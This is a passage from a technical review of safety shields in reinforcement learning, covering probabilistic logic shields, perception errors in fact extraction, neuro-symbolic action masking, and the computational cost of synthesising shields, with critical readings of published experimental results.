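Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if the shield has perfect safety information in every state. Each action's probability of being safe is then 0 or 1, the shielded policy is always safe, and the penalty disappears. This leaves the standard policy gradient for the shielded policy, so the standard convergence results apply. For neural networks, those results generally guarantee only a local optimum. There is no convergence proof for the case where the facts are uncertain.

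### Experiments in Stars, Pacman and Car Racing

The 2023 experiments used three games, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid without walking into fires. Pacman replaces the fires with moving ghosts. In Car Racing, the agent must complete a lap without driving on the grass. All agents trained for 600,000 steps, with five random seeds.

The Stars shield used four sensors, one for each neighbouring cell. The Pacman shield had twelve and looked two steps ahead, assuming that the agent would stand still after its first move and that a ghost could move to any neighbouring cell. The car's rules covered grass in front, on the left and on the right. For example, if there was grass on the left but not on the right, both steering left and accelerating counted as unsafe.

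Yang and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO and with a rejecting shield by Hunt and colleagues (2021), which used the same sensors and rules. The table shows the number of violations over all of training, scaled so that 0 means none and 1 is the top of the range for that task. The noisy sensors were neural networks that were more than 99 per cent accurate.

| Task | PPO | Rejecting, perfect sensors | Reweighting, perfect sensors | Rejecting, noisy sensors | Reweighting, noisy sensors |
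|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable actions | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random action effects | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

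With perfect sensors, reweighting reportedly reduced violations by 50.2 per cent compared with PPO and 25.7 per cent compared with the rejecting shield. These figures seem to be percentage-point differences on a scale from 0 to 1, not relative reductions. The table's averages are 0.78 for PPO, 0.58 for the rejecting shield and 0.34 for reweighting, which puts reweighting 44 points below PPO and 24 below the rejecting shield. Returns were similar for all three, with reweighting 0.5 points above PPO and 4.8 above the rejecting shield.

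PPO is a weak baseline here because it had no safety sensors and the car lost no points for driving on grass. The comparison with the rejecting shield is more informative, but about four fifths of the average gap comes from Car Racing, where the rejecting shield did worse than no shield when its sensors were perfect. The paper's explanation is that the sensors don't capture the car's inertia, so an agent has to be able to act a little unsafely to learn. In the two Pacman tasks, the gap was less than 0.1. The experiments also used the α that led to the fewest violations in each task, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

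Even with "perfect sensors", the shielded agents stopped violating the rule altogether only in the easier version of Stars. A score of 0.65 in the easier Pacman task corresponds to about 4,500 collisions with a ghost during training. The sensors located the ghosts correctly, but that wasn't enough information to guarantee safety, because by the time a ghost was two cells away, it may already have been too late to escape.

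### Which part of the method does the work

Yang and colleagues tested the two parts of the gradient separately by training some agents with only the shielded policy gradient and others with only the safety penalty. With perfect sensors, violations were 10.8 per cent lower with both parts than with the shielded gradient alone, and 24.7 per cent lower than with the penalty alone. With noisy sensors, the differences were 15.5 and 25.5 per cent.

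The easier version of Stars shows why the penalty matters when the facts are uncertain. With perfect sensors, the shielded gradient alone brought violations to zero. With noisy sensors, it scored 0.29 on violations and 0.95 on return, while the full method, with the penalty, scored 0.01 and 0.74. Without the penalty, the agents had learned to take risks that raised their return, as one would expect if the network can offset the shield's reweighting by giving risky actions more probability.

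In Car Racing, the shield added little. On the smoother track with perfect sensors, agents trained with the penalty alone had fewer violations than those trained with the full method (0.14 against 0.21) and a much higher return (1.00 against 0.62). On the other track, the two methods performed similarly. So the largest improvement over the rejecting shield came mostly from training the policy to be safe according to the rules, rather than from correcting its actions.

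In the tests with noisy sensors, values of the penalty weight α between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best. When α was 5, violations in the easier version of Stars rose from 0.01 to 0.50, and the return fell from 0.74 to 0.17.

### A harder test from 2026

Grid worlds with four sensors need only short programs. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) used PLPG as a baseline on puzzles with many more constraints: Sudoku, graph colouring and N-Queens, in which the agent places N queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. They measured the share of training episodes with at least one illegal move.

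PLPG's violation rate ranged from 5.9 per cent, on the smallest Sudoku and one of the graphs, to 98.2 per cent with ten queens. It was 10.4 per cent with four queens and 41.6 per cent with eight. When the Sudoku digits were images of handwriting, it rose from 16.1 per cent on a 2 × 2 board to 53.7 per cent on a 5 × 5 board. PPO broke the rules in nearly every episode of most of these tasks, so PLPG was still a considerable improvement in all but the largest. Han and colleagues' method learns which facts hold in a state and then strictly masks every action whose preconditions fail, and its violation rate was never above 6.1 per cent.

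Part of the difference is that small risks add up over a long puzzle. If each of 25 moves has a 0.8 per cent chance of being illegal, about 18 per cent of episodes contain a violation. There is also little to gain from leaving a doubtful move some probability in a game like Sudoku, where exact rules make every move either legal or illegal.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, by Debot, Venturato and colleagues, presents software for building custom environments in the dungeon game MiniHack. Researchers can use it to test such shields on other tasks.

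### Several agents, each with its own shield

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own ProbLog program, which reweights the agent's policy based on that agent's view of the situation. The computation therefore grows only linearly with the number of agents. They use "safe" to mean any behaviour that whoever writes the rules wants, including cooperation.

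They also extend the method to Q-learning, which has no policy gradient to follow. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts its value estimates Q(s, a) to reduce their squared difference from a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Chatterji and Acar add the safety penalty and minimise

E[(r + γX − Q(s, a))² − α log P_π⁺(safe | s)].

In the off-policy version, X is the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. In the on-policy version, it is the value of the action the agent takes next. There is a proof of convergence to the best safe policy when the safety information is perfect and the values are stored in a table or are a linear function of known features, but there is no such proof for neural networks. In one trial, a single agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving the middle of the track. The shield made no significant difference to safety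 there, and agents without one already scored above 0.9 on most runs.

The safety guarantee for a group follows from the single-agent proof. In every state, each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe as its original policy, judged by that agent's own rules. Chatterji and Acar add that the group is strictly safer whenever some agent's original policy breaks its rules, but this isn't always true, because reweighting doesn't change an agent's policy when all its actions are equally unsafe.

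They note that the guarantee is weaker than that of the factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues (2021), which ensure safety at every step, because here safety improves only in expectation. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agents do jointly unless the rules do. For example, two cars on either side of an empty lane may collide if each has a rule under which moving into the lane is safe.

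Most of the experiments used games from game theory. In Stag-Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. They get 5 each if both choose the stag, but a player who hunts it alone receives a penalty. Hunting a hare always earns a small reward (2 each if both players do it). In Centipede, the players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop while a pot of money grows. Stopping gives a player slightly more than half the pot, so each has a reason to stop before the other does. The results are averages over the last 50 episodes of training, with five seeds.

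| Game | Agents | Average reward | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag-Hunt | PPO | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Stag-Hunt | PPO, shield against hunting hares | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Stag-Hunt | PPO, shield for a 60/40 mix | 2.57 | 0.58 |
| Centipede | PPO | 42.35 | 0.83 |
| Centipede | PPO, shield against stopping | 100.50 | 1.00 |
| Centipede | Q-learning | 34.62 | 0.68 |
| Centipede | Q-learning, shield against stopping | 100.50 | 1.00 |

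The perfect scores follow from the rules. Each game has two actions and the shield forbids one of them, so the agents cooperate from the first episode and have nothing left to learn. Shielding can determine which equilibrium a group ends up in, but these scores are not evidence that the agents have learned to cooperate.

The 60/40 shield was meant to move the agent towards an equilibrium of Stag-Hunt in which each player chooses the stag 60 per cent of the time. It compares the agent's last 50 choices with this target and gives an action a lower safety value the further its frequency is from the target. As published, however, the formula can't have any effect, because the two actions are always equally far from their targets. An agent that has chosen the stag 80 per cent of the time, for example, is 20 points above the target for the stag and 20 points below the target for the hare. Both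 actions get the same safety value, so reweighting doesn't change the policy and the penalty has no gradient. The reported shift to 0.58 must therefore depend on something missing from the published formulas.

A version of Stag-Hunt on a 5 × 5 grid left more room for learning. Two agents could harvest plants for 2 points or hunt a stag together for 10 points each, but an agent that hunted the stag alone lost 2 points. Without shields, they almost never caught a stag and earned 13.7 points per episode. A weak shield, which only required them to hunt when both were already next to the stag, raised this to 68.5. A strong shield, which also made them walk to the stag and wait there for each other, raised it to 386.9. The strong shield is close to a complete handwritten strategy, so the weak one better shows what a few rules can add to learning.

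Chatterji and Acar shielded only some of the agents in groups of five. Cooperation grew with the number of shielded agents, especially when all five shared the same neural networks, because the safety penalty for the shielded agents then also changed the policy of the others. Cooperation grew even in a game where it was against the agents' interests, because money put into a common pot was multiplied by 0.5 on average before being divided equally. Unshielded agents that shared networks with shielded ones still contributed more, and the group's average reward fell.

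## Turning sensor readings into the facts the rules need

A shield cannot apply a rule about obstacles directly to a camera image, because the image is only a grid of numbers. The system first has to turn those numbers into statements such as "there is an obstacle in front", a step called fact extraction. A neural network usually does this, and it sometimes makes mistakes. The proofs in the earlier sections take the extracted facts as given, so they do not cover these mistakes.

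### How errors pass through the rules

For their three games, Yang and colleagues trained image networks with one output per fact. The training images for Stars and Pacman were 3,000 random boards, each with 30 fires and 30 stars. The networks were more than 99 per cent accurate on 100 separate images, and they stayed fixed while the agents learned.

A network can miss dangers at a much higher rate than its overall error rate. On a 15 × 15 board with 30 fires, about 13 per cent of cells contain a fire. If 1 per cent of readings are wrong and all the mistakes are missed fires, the network misses about 7.5 per cent of the fires. With four readings per step, it makes about eight mistakes in a 200-step episode.

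How much a mistake matters depends on the rules. Suppose the network gives a fact probability p and the facts are independent. For an action a,

P(safe | a) = p × P(safe | a, fact true) + (1 − p) × P(safe | a, fact false).

An error in p therefore changes the result by the error times the difference between the two safety values. In the car example, a 0.8 probability of an obstacle in front gave accelerating a safety of 0.28. If glare on the lens lowers that probability to 0.3, the result rises to 0.73, and the shield lets the car accelerate far more often. A mistake about the obstacle on the left has no effect here, because no rule connects that obstacle with accelerating.

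### Rounding a reading or keeping its probability

Rejecting shields round each fact's probability to true or false, usually at a threshold of 0.5, while the reweighting shield carries the probabilities through the rules. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) also carries probabilities through its rules, which cover several time steps. It classifies sequences of images, but a shield could use the same calculation.

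In their example, a car must not be going fast if the driver was tired or the road was blocked one step earlier. At the first step, the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the driver is tired and 0.3 that the road is blocked. At the second, it gives a probability of 0.3 that the car is going fast. Then

P(tired or blocked) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86,

P(violation) = 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258.

After rounding, the driver is tired, the road is clear and the car is slow, so the calculated risk is zero, even though the chance of a violation is one in four. A designer could round more cautiously, for example by treating the car as fast whenever the probability exceeds 0.05, but this would produce more false alarms.

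Yang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that rounding harms safety even when sensors are more than 99 per cent accurate, but their experiment does not show this. With such sensors, the rejecting shield scored 24.5 points worse on violations than the reweighting shield. The gap was slightly larger with perfect sensors, which leave nothing to round. The rejecting shield's average score was also no worse with noisy sensors (0.55) than with perfect ones (0.58). The two shields also train the policy differently, so the gap may not come from rounding. The calculation above is a better argument for keeping the probabilities.

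Keeping the probabilities helps only if they are calibrated, that is, if facts given a probability of 0.3 are true about 30 per cent of the time. A network's probabilities can become miscalibrated when the images change, for example in fog. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) therefore adds an estimate of how uncertain the network's prediction is. The agent either discards very uncertain predictions or gives them less weight, and relies more on what it inferred from earlier observations.

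### When one fact depends on another

ProbLog's assumption that facts are independent was harmless in the car example, but it can make a shield badly misjudge risk when a rule combines several facts. Suppose a car can escape a collision by swerving left or right, so it crashes only if both lanes are blocked. The network gives each lane a 10 per cent chance of being blocked. ProbLog treats these facts as independent, so it calculates the risk of a crash as 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But if the only thing that could block either lane is a lorry lying across both, the risk is 10 per cent. A shield with a limit of 5 per cent would then allow an action with twice the permitted risk.

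If two facts have probabilities p and q, the probability that both are true can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to the smaller of p and q. Assuming the facts are independent fixes it at p × q.

The designer can fix the example by adding a fact for the lorry and two rules under which it blocks both lanes. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls independence a modelling choice rather than a requirement. But the designer has to know about the dependency in advance.

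Independence causes another problem when the network learns its facts from the rules instead of from labelled images. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. With independent facts,

P(rule satisfied) = 1 − P(red) × P(green).

Training pushes this towards 1, which it can reach only if one of the two probabilities is zero. So the network becomes certain that one particular lamp is off, even if the image contains no evidence about which. A network that represents the lamps jointly could give "only red" and "only green" a probability of 0.5 each. The paper proves that rules in general cause the same bias towards certainty.

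Other researchers doubted that this matters in typical applications. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) replied with an experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, labeled only by whether the two digits differed. All 20 training runs learned to predict this label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and vice versa. The labels are the same under either reading, so the network should ideally stay unsure about the digits. A network that treats the facts as independent can't stay unsure and still predict the label. The paper also points out that independent facts can't correctly describe a scene when something blocks part of a car's view. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a type of network that can represent dependencies between facts.

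### Facts that no sensor measures

Even perfect readings are not enough if they omit something that matters for safety. In the cliff example, a car five units from the edge can stop if its speed is 3 but not if its speed is 4. A shield that reads only the distance has to treat the two cases alike, so it must either block a safe car or let one that cannot stop in time continue.

The Car Racing shield had this problem because its sensors did not capture inertia. The published rules also do not use the front sensor, so every action counts as safe when there is grass ahead and track on both sides.

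With perfect sensors, the rejecting shield reportedly caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield. Like the earlier percentages, this seems to be a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 31 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the rejecting shield that sometimes accepted any action. With noisy sensors, accepting any action half the time lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.47 on the smoother track and from 0.51 to 0.45 on the curvier one. This suggests that the shield itself contributed to the violations. But the evidence is weak, because they picked the best of several settings and the others gave erratic results. For example, accepting any action a fifth of the time raised the score on the curvier track to 0.95.

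### Learning the facts from broken rules

Labelling every fact in thousands of images takes a lot of work. Neuro-symbolic Action Masking (NSAM), which Han and colleagues compared with PLPG, needs only one label per move, showing whether the move broke a rule.

The 5 × 5 Sudoku example has 125 facts, one for each digit in each cell, and 782 constraints, such as that a cell can't contain both a 1 and a 2. Before training, NSAM compiles the constraints into a circuit called a probabilistic sentential decision diagram. The circuit consists of AND and OR gates, and each OR gate divides probability among its inputs using weights that add up to 1. Any state that breaks a constraint gets probability zero, whatever the weights are. The five facts about a single cell have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but the constraints allow only six, because the cell is empty or contains one of five digits. The circuit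 can also represent dependencies between facts, such as a traffic light being red or green but never both. Compilation can take a lot of computation, but NSAM does it only once.

A neural network then takes the board as input and sets the circuit's weights, which gives a probability for every possible state. NSAM trains this network using the preconditions of the moves. For example, the agent may place a 3 in a cell only if there is no 3 in the same row or column. The circuit adds up the probabilities of all states in which this condition holds to get a total, p̂. If the move turns out to be legal, the loss is −log p̂, and if it breaks a rule, the loss is −log(1 − p̂). If the network gives p̂ = 0.9 for an illegal move, the loss is 2.3, so training shifts probability towards states with a 3 already in that row or column. The legal-or-illegal label does not show where the 3 is, but the results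 of other moves narrow down its position.

To choose a move, NSAM finds the most likely state, masks every move whose precondition fails there, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It trains the policy with the masked probabilities, which avoids the mismatch described earlier. Taking the most likely state is also a form of rounding, but it rounds the whole board at once, so the result never contradicts the constraints, though it can still be wrong. If a cell contains a 1 with probability 0.4, a 4 with probability 0.35 and a 2 with probability 0.25, the most likely state may have a 1 there. The mask could then allow a 4 elsewhere in the same row, despite a 35 per cent chance that this is illegal.

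The table shows the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the final reward, averaged over five runs.

| Task | PPO | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 Sudoku | 100%, −5.2 | 18.3%, −3.3 | 4.3%, 2.7 |
| 5 × 5 Sudoku from images | 100%, −2.2 | 53.7%, −1.4 | 2.5%, 0.8 |
| 8-Queens | 100%, −0.1 | 41.6%, 1.0 | 1.1%, 1.0 |
| 10-Queens | 100%, −0.6 | 98.2%, −1.6 | 1.5%, 1.0 |
| Graph colouring, second graph | 100%, −2.8 | 18.7%, −2.8 | 0.7%, 1.0 |

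NSAM had or tied for the highest reward in all 16 tasks. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network, learning became very unstable. After training on a single illegal move, NSAM lowered the probability of four related moves, while a method that only penalises violations lowered the probability of that one move.

The comparison with PLPG has limits. Han and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, and in their experimental section they give settings for NSAM but don't explain how they tuned PLPG, which is sensitive to its penalty weight. They also don't say there which facts PLPG received or how accurate those facts were. PLPG might therefore do much better than 98.2 per cent on 10-Queens with other settings.

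NSAM's masks are unreliable at first, because the network has not yet learned to read the board. NSAM's violation rate was somewhat higher early in training, then fell quickly to near zero, and stayed below PPO's throughout. Early mistakes are harmless in a puzzle, but a car that learned this way would need examples of crashes, which its designer would have to take from a simulator or old records. A wrong mask can also block a legal move. The agent then gets no label for that move, although what it learns from related moves may correct the error.

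### What a guarantee means when the facts are learned

A shield's proof guarantees that the agent is safe if the facts are right, but good decisions during training don't show that they are. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Its network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since the car has to stop for both. Every decision is then correct until someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights. The ambulance could satisfy its formal rules and still drive into a pedestrian that the network classified as a red light.

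If the network's error rate is known, the designer can include it in the guarantee. Suppose the facts are right with probability at least 0.99 at every step, whatever has happened before, and a single wrong fact may lead to harm. An absolute shield then guarantees only a 0.99²⁰⁰ probability, or about 13 per cent, of staying safe for 200 steps. The actual probability of staying safe may be much higher, because many mistakes do no damage.

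In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) make the network output a set of possible states instead of one. Conformal prediction, a standard method, makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. The researchers tested this on a simulated aircraft following a taxiway centreline. Larger sets made failures less likely but more often left the aircraft stuck with no allowed action.

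The 95 per cent figure applies only if the images seen in operation resemble those used to choose the size of the sets. A shield changes where the aircraft goes, and therefore which images it sees, so Scarbro and colleagues do not prove a safety guarantee for the complete system.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this difficulty by measuring errors separately for each true state. They count how often the network gives each output in that state and compute a Clopper-Pearson range for each rate. These rates do not depend on how often the agent visits the state. The shield then tracks a belief, which is the probability of each true state given all the actions and readings so far. Because the error rates are ranges, the probabilities in the belief are ranges too.

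For example, suppose an aircraft is stationary either near the centreline or near the edge, and the probability that it is near the centreline is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now outputs "centre". It does so with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the aircraft is near the centreline and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is near the edge. In the worst case, the new probability that the aircraft is near the centreline is

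(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

If an action is safe only near the centreline, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 allows it, and one that requires 0.6 blocks it.

Let β be this required probability, and let γ be the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one more step. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with a chosen confidence in the measured error rates, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. They assume that the shield always has an action to allow.

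In the taxiing test, with γ = 1, β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety was 36 per cent. With error rates drawn at random from the ranges, 66 per cent of runs avoided failure, including the 26.5 per cent that got stuck. To guarantee 99 per cent over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9995, and the shield would probably block almost every action. Better sensors helped more than a stricter shield could. In CartPole, where each reading almost identified the true state, even the simplest shields kept 97 to 99 per cent of runs safe.

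The guarantee applies only while the network's error rates stay as measured, so a dirty lens or unfamiliar weather can invalidate it even though the proof is correct.

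## The cost of computing a shield from a model

A shield that looks ahead needs a model as well as correct facts, and computing the shield from the model can take the most computation of any step. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the backward search for dangerous states takes time linear in the size of the model. Computing the least risk takes time linear in the number of states, actions and steps of look-ahead. Doubling the size of the model therefore only doubles the time, but each new component multiplies the number of states, as in the earlier example of users sharing a resource.

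### How the model grows

Suppose four robots share a 10 × 10 grid. Each can be in 100 places, so together they have 100⁴ = 100 million possible positions. If each robot can stay put or move in four directions, there are up to 5⁴ = 625 joint moves from each position, or up to about 60 billion combinations of position and move. A fifth robot would multiply the number of positions by 100.

Rules with deadlines multiply the number of states further. For example, if a robot must answer every request within five steps, and one answer settles all open requests, the shield needs a timer with six states, one for "no open request" and five for the number of steps left. With ten such rules for ten kinds of request, the timers have 6¹⁰ combinations, about 60 million. Combined with the robots' positions, that makes 6 × 10¹⁵ states. Storing one bit per state to record whether it is safe would take more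 than 750 terabytes.

This is called state explosion. The algorithm still runs in time linear in the size of its input, but that input is exponentially larger than the description the designer wrote.

### Rules that need a lot of memory

A single rule can also require a large automaton. The usual translation from LTL first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. For a formula of length n, it can have about 2ⁿ states. A shield needs a deterministic automaton, whose memory state follows from the events so far, so the translation then builds a second automaton that tracks the set of states the first one could be in. An automaton with 2ⁿ states has 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets, so the size of the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

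Some rules need this much memory. Suppose a screen shows a series of n-bit codes, and when a prompt appears, the agent must enter a code that the screen has not shown. The formula can compare codes bit by bit, so its length grows only polynomially with n. But the automaton must record which codes have appeared. There are 2ⁿ possible codes, so it must distinguish 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of them.

Most safety rules need far less. The table gives the number of memory states for some common forms, not counting the error state.

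| Rule | Memory states |
|---|---|
| b never happens | 1 |
| Whenever r is false, g holds at the next step | 2 |
| An answer follows each request within k steps | k + 1 |
| An answer follows each request exactly k steps later | 2ᵏ |
| The agent enters an n-bit code not shown before | at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ |

The number of states therefore depends on the wording of the deadline. "Within five steps" takes 6 states, but "exactly five steps later" takes 32, because the shield has to store whether a request arrived at each of the last five steps.

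Restricting the language in which rules are written can also make a shield easier to compute. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) uses LTL formulas that contain no "until" operator once every "not" has been moved directly in front of a basic fact. These formulas always express safety rules, so computing the shield only requires solving a safety game, which takes time linear in the size of the game graph, whereas general LTL leads to a harder kind of game. The automaton built from the formula can still be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Another restricted language, GR(1), also allows some "eventually" goals, and solving its games takes time cubic in the size of the game graph.

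### Solving the easy rules first

Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk involve only a fixed number of past positions, so Cano and colleagues can build the game without translating a formula. For a rule of order k, with |S| positions and |A| actions, their basic bound on running time is proportional to |S|ᵏ⁺¹ × |A|.

For a jerk limit (k = 3) on a grid of 41 × 41 positions with 25 actions, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. But a vehicle cannot jump across the grid, so the algorithm only has to consider histories in which each position is reachable from the one before. If the vehicle can reach at most B positions in one step, the bound falls to |S| × Bᵏ × |A|, which is about 2 billion operations for B = 36.

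Researchers compared three methods in August 2026. The baseline stores the last k + 1 positions, while the direct method stores only k, because the next position supplies the missing one. The staged method first solves the game with only the position and speed limits and discards every history from which the vehicle cannot obey them. It then adds the acceleration limit, then the jerk limit, and so on. All three methods produce the same shield. The table shows synthesis times on a MacBook with an M2 chip, with a 60-second limit on each attempt.

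| Grid | Highest difference limited | Baseline | Direct | Staged | Memory, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | Third (jerk) | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 219 MB |
| 20 × 20 | Fifth | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s | 132 MB |
| 470 × 120 | Fourth (snap) | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 956 MB |
| 540 × 120 | Fourth (snap) | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 883 MB |
| 540 × 120, looser limits | Fourth (snap) | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | – |

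On the 20 × 20 grid, the baseline needed 4.7 gigabytes of memory, about 35 times as much as the staged method. The staged method did best when the early limits ruled out many histories. These limits removed about 90 per cent of histories in the third and fourth rows but none in the last. In another test on a 20 × 20 grid, where only the last stage removed any histories, the staged method took 6.5 seconds and the direct method took 5.4. Strict rules can therefore reduce the computation needed to produce a shield.

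### Leaving out what safety does not need

Shrinking the model before solving it is often the most effective remedy. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that shielded learning scales because its models keep only the features relevant to safety. The 2025 review states that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, citing the paper by Jansen and colleagues that introduced the delta-shield.

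*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of that work, describes the tests in detail. The largest used a Pac-Man maze with four ghosts. The full MDP has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because each state records which dots have been eaten. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player, and leaving them out reduces the MDP to about 10¹² states.

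For each decision, the shield looked only 10 steps ahead instead of solving the full model at once, which left models of about a million states. It also considered the ghosts one at a time and then combined the risks as if they were independent. The table shows the computing time on one desktop processor core and the share of the 300 training games that the agent won.

| Maze | Ghosts | Separate checks | Time | Won without shield | Won with shield |
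|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed. If the player is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, it can escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so both separate risks are close to zero. The combined figure is then also close to zero, even though the player is trapped. The "billions of states" claim is correct about the size of the environment, but the shield looked only a short way ahead and treated the ghosts approximately.

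Shielding only the most dangerous places also saves computation. In a warehouse with several forklifts, most of the danger was near the exit, where they all had to deliver their packages. Shielding the eight crossings closest to the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more crossings made little difference.

Someone has to decide which features to leave out, and a wrong choice can make the shield unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* automates this step for one family of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe. The software generates the safety model from the environment's definition, so the two match by construction. Before training, it computes the risk of every action in every state once and stores the results. At each step, a wrapper around the environment looks up these risks and gives the learning algorithm a mask. For other environments,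 the user still has to write the model and a function that translates observations into its states. The software also lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small state spaces.

### Storing sets of states compactly

Symbolic methods avoid listing states individually. A common one uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions about their bits. In every diagram, the questions come in a fixed order, and identical parts of the graph are merged.

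Suppose two robots each have a position written as 20 bits, and they collide if the positions are equal. About a million of the roughly one trillion (2⁴⁰) joint states are collisions. A binary decision diagram that compares the first bit of each position, then the second, and so on can represent all of these collision states with only about 60 nodes. The search for dangerous states can then work on whole sets, using a few diagram operations to find every state that leads into a given set.

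The size of the diagram depends on the order in which it tests the bits. If it tests all 20 bits of the first position before any bit of the second, it must distinguish every possible value of the first position, which takes more than a million nodes. For some sets, every order gives a large diagram.

In 2017, Zhu and colleagues compared an explicit method and a BDD method with two tools for general LTL. The explicit method beat those tools on short formulas, but the BDD method performed best overall. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) describes a symbolic automaton for safety formulas. The size of the automaton's symbolic description is only exponential in the length of the formula, but solving the game can still take doubly exponential time, which no method can avoid in the worst case. Symbolic methods have not replaced explicit ones in practice. The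 MiniGridSafe software still used explicit computation in June 2026, though its developers planned to add symbolic computation.

### Computing only near the current state

An agent visits only a small part of a large model, so a shield can analyse just the states within reach at run time. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) is an early example. In three steps, a robot on the 10 × 10 grid can reach at most 25 cells. Four robots therefore have at most 25⁴, or about 390,000, joint positions, compared with 100 million on the whole grid. But the advantage shrinks quickly with longer look-ahead. Within five steps, the robots can reach up to 61⁴, or about 14 million, joint positions.

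A backup policy can greatly reduce this computation, because the shield then has to check only one continuation instead of all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple controller and a region in which it can keep the system safe forever. Before accepting an action, the shield predicts whether the controller could bring the system back to this region within N steps. If not, the controller takes over immediately.

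The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns the system's motion from data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The shield divides the allowed risk among the steps, so for a total risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, each check may have a 0.001 per cent chance of being wrong. A shield that used simulation would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to establish a risk that small with 95 per cent confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the uncertainty with formulas instead, so a smaller permitted risk does not take longer to check.

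The computing time grows roughly linearly with N. A smaller N reduces this time but makes the shield more cautious, because the controller has less time to return to its safe region. Beyond some point, a larger N hardly changes the shield. The checks still take up most of the training time if they run at every step. The guarantee also depends on having the controller and its safe region in advance.

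### Dividing the work between agents

With several agents, the designer can compute one shield for each agent or group instead of a single shield for everyone. The four robots form six pairs, and each pair has 100² = 10,000 joint positions, so six pairwise shields cover 60,000 positions instead of 100 million. But this can fail, just as treating the ghosts separately can, because a robot between two others may be able to avoid either one but not both.

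*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable when agents act separately on their own information, but it cites several methods that work, including the multi-agent shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues (2021) and the decentralised shields of Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022).

Decentralised shields have to be less permissive than a central shield. In the earlier example, two cars are on either side of an empty lane, and each can stay or move into it. Three of the four combinations are safe, since the cars collide only if both move. A central shield can allow all three, but separate shields that cannot communicate have to choose in advance which car may move, so they allow at most two.

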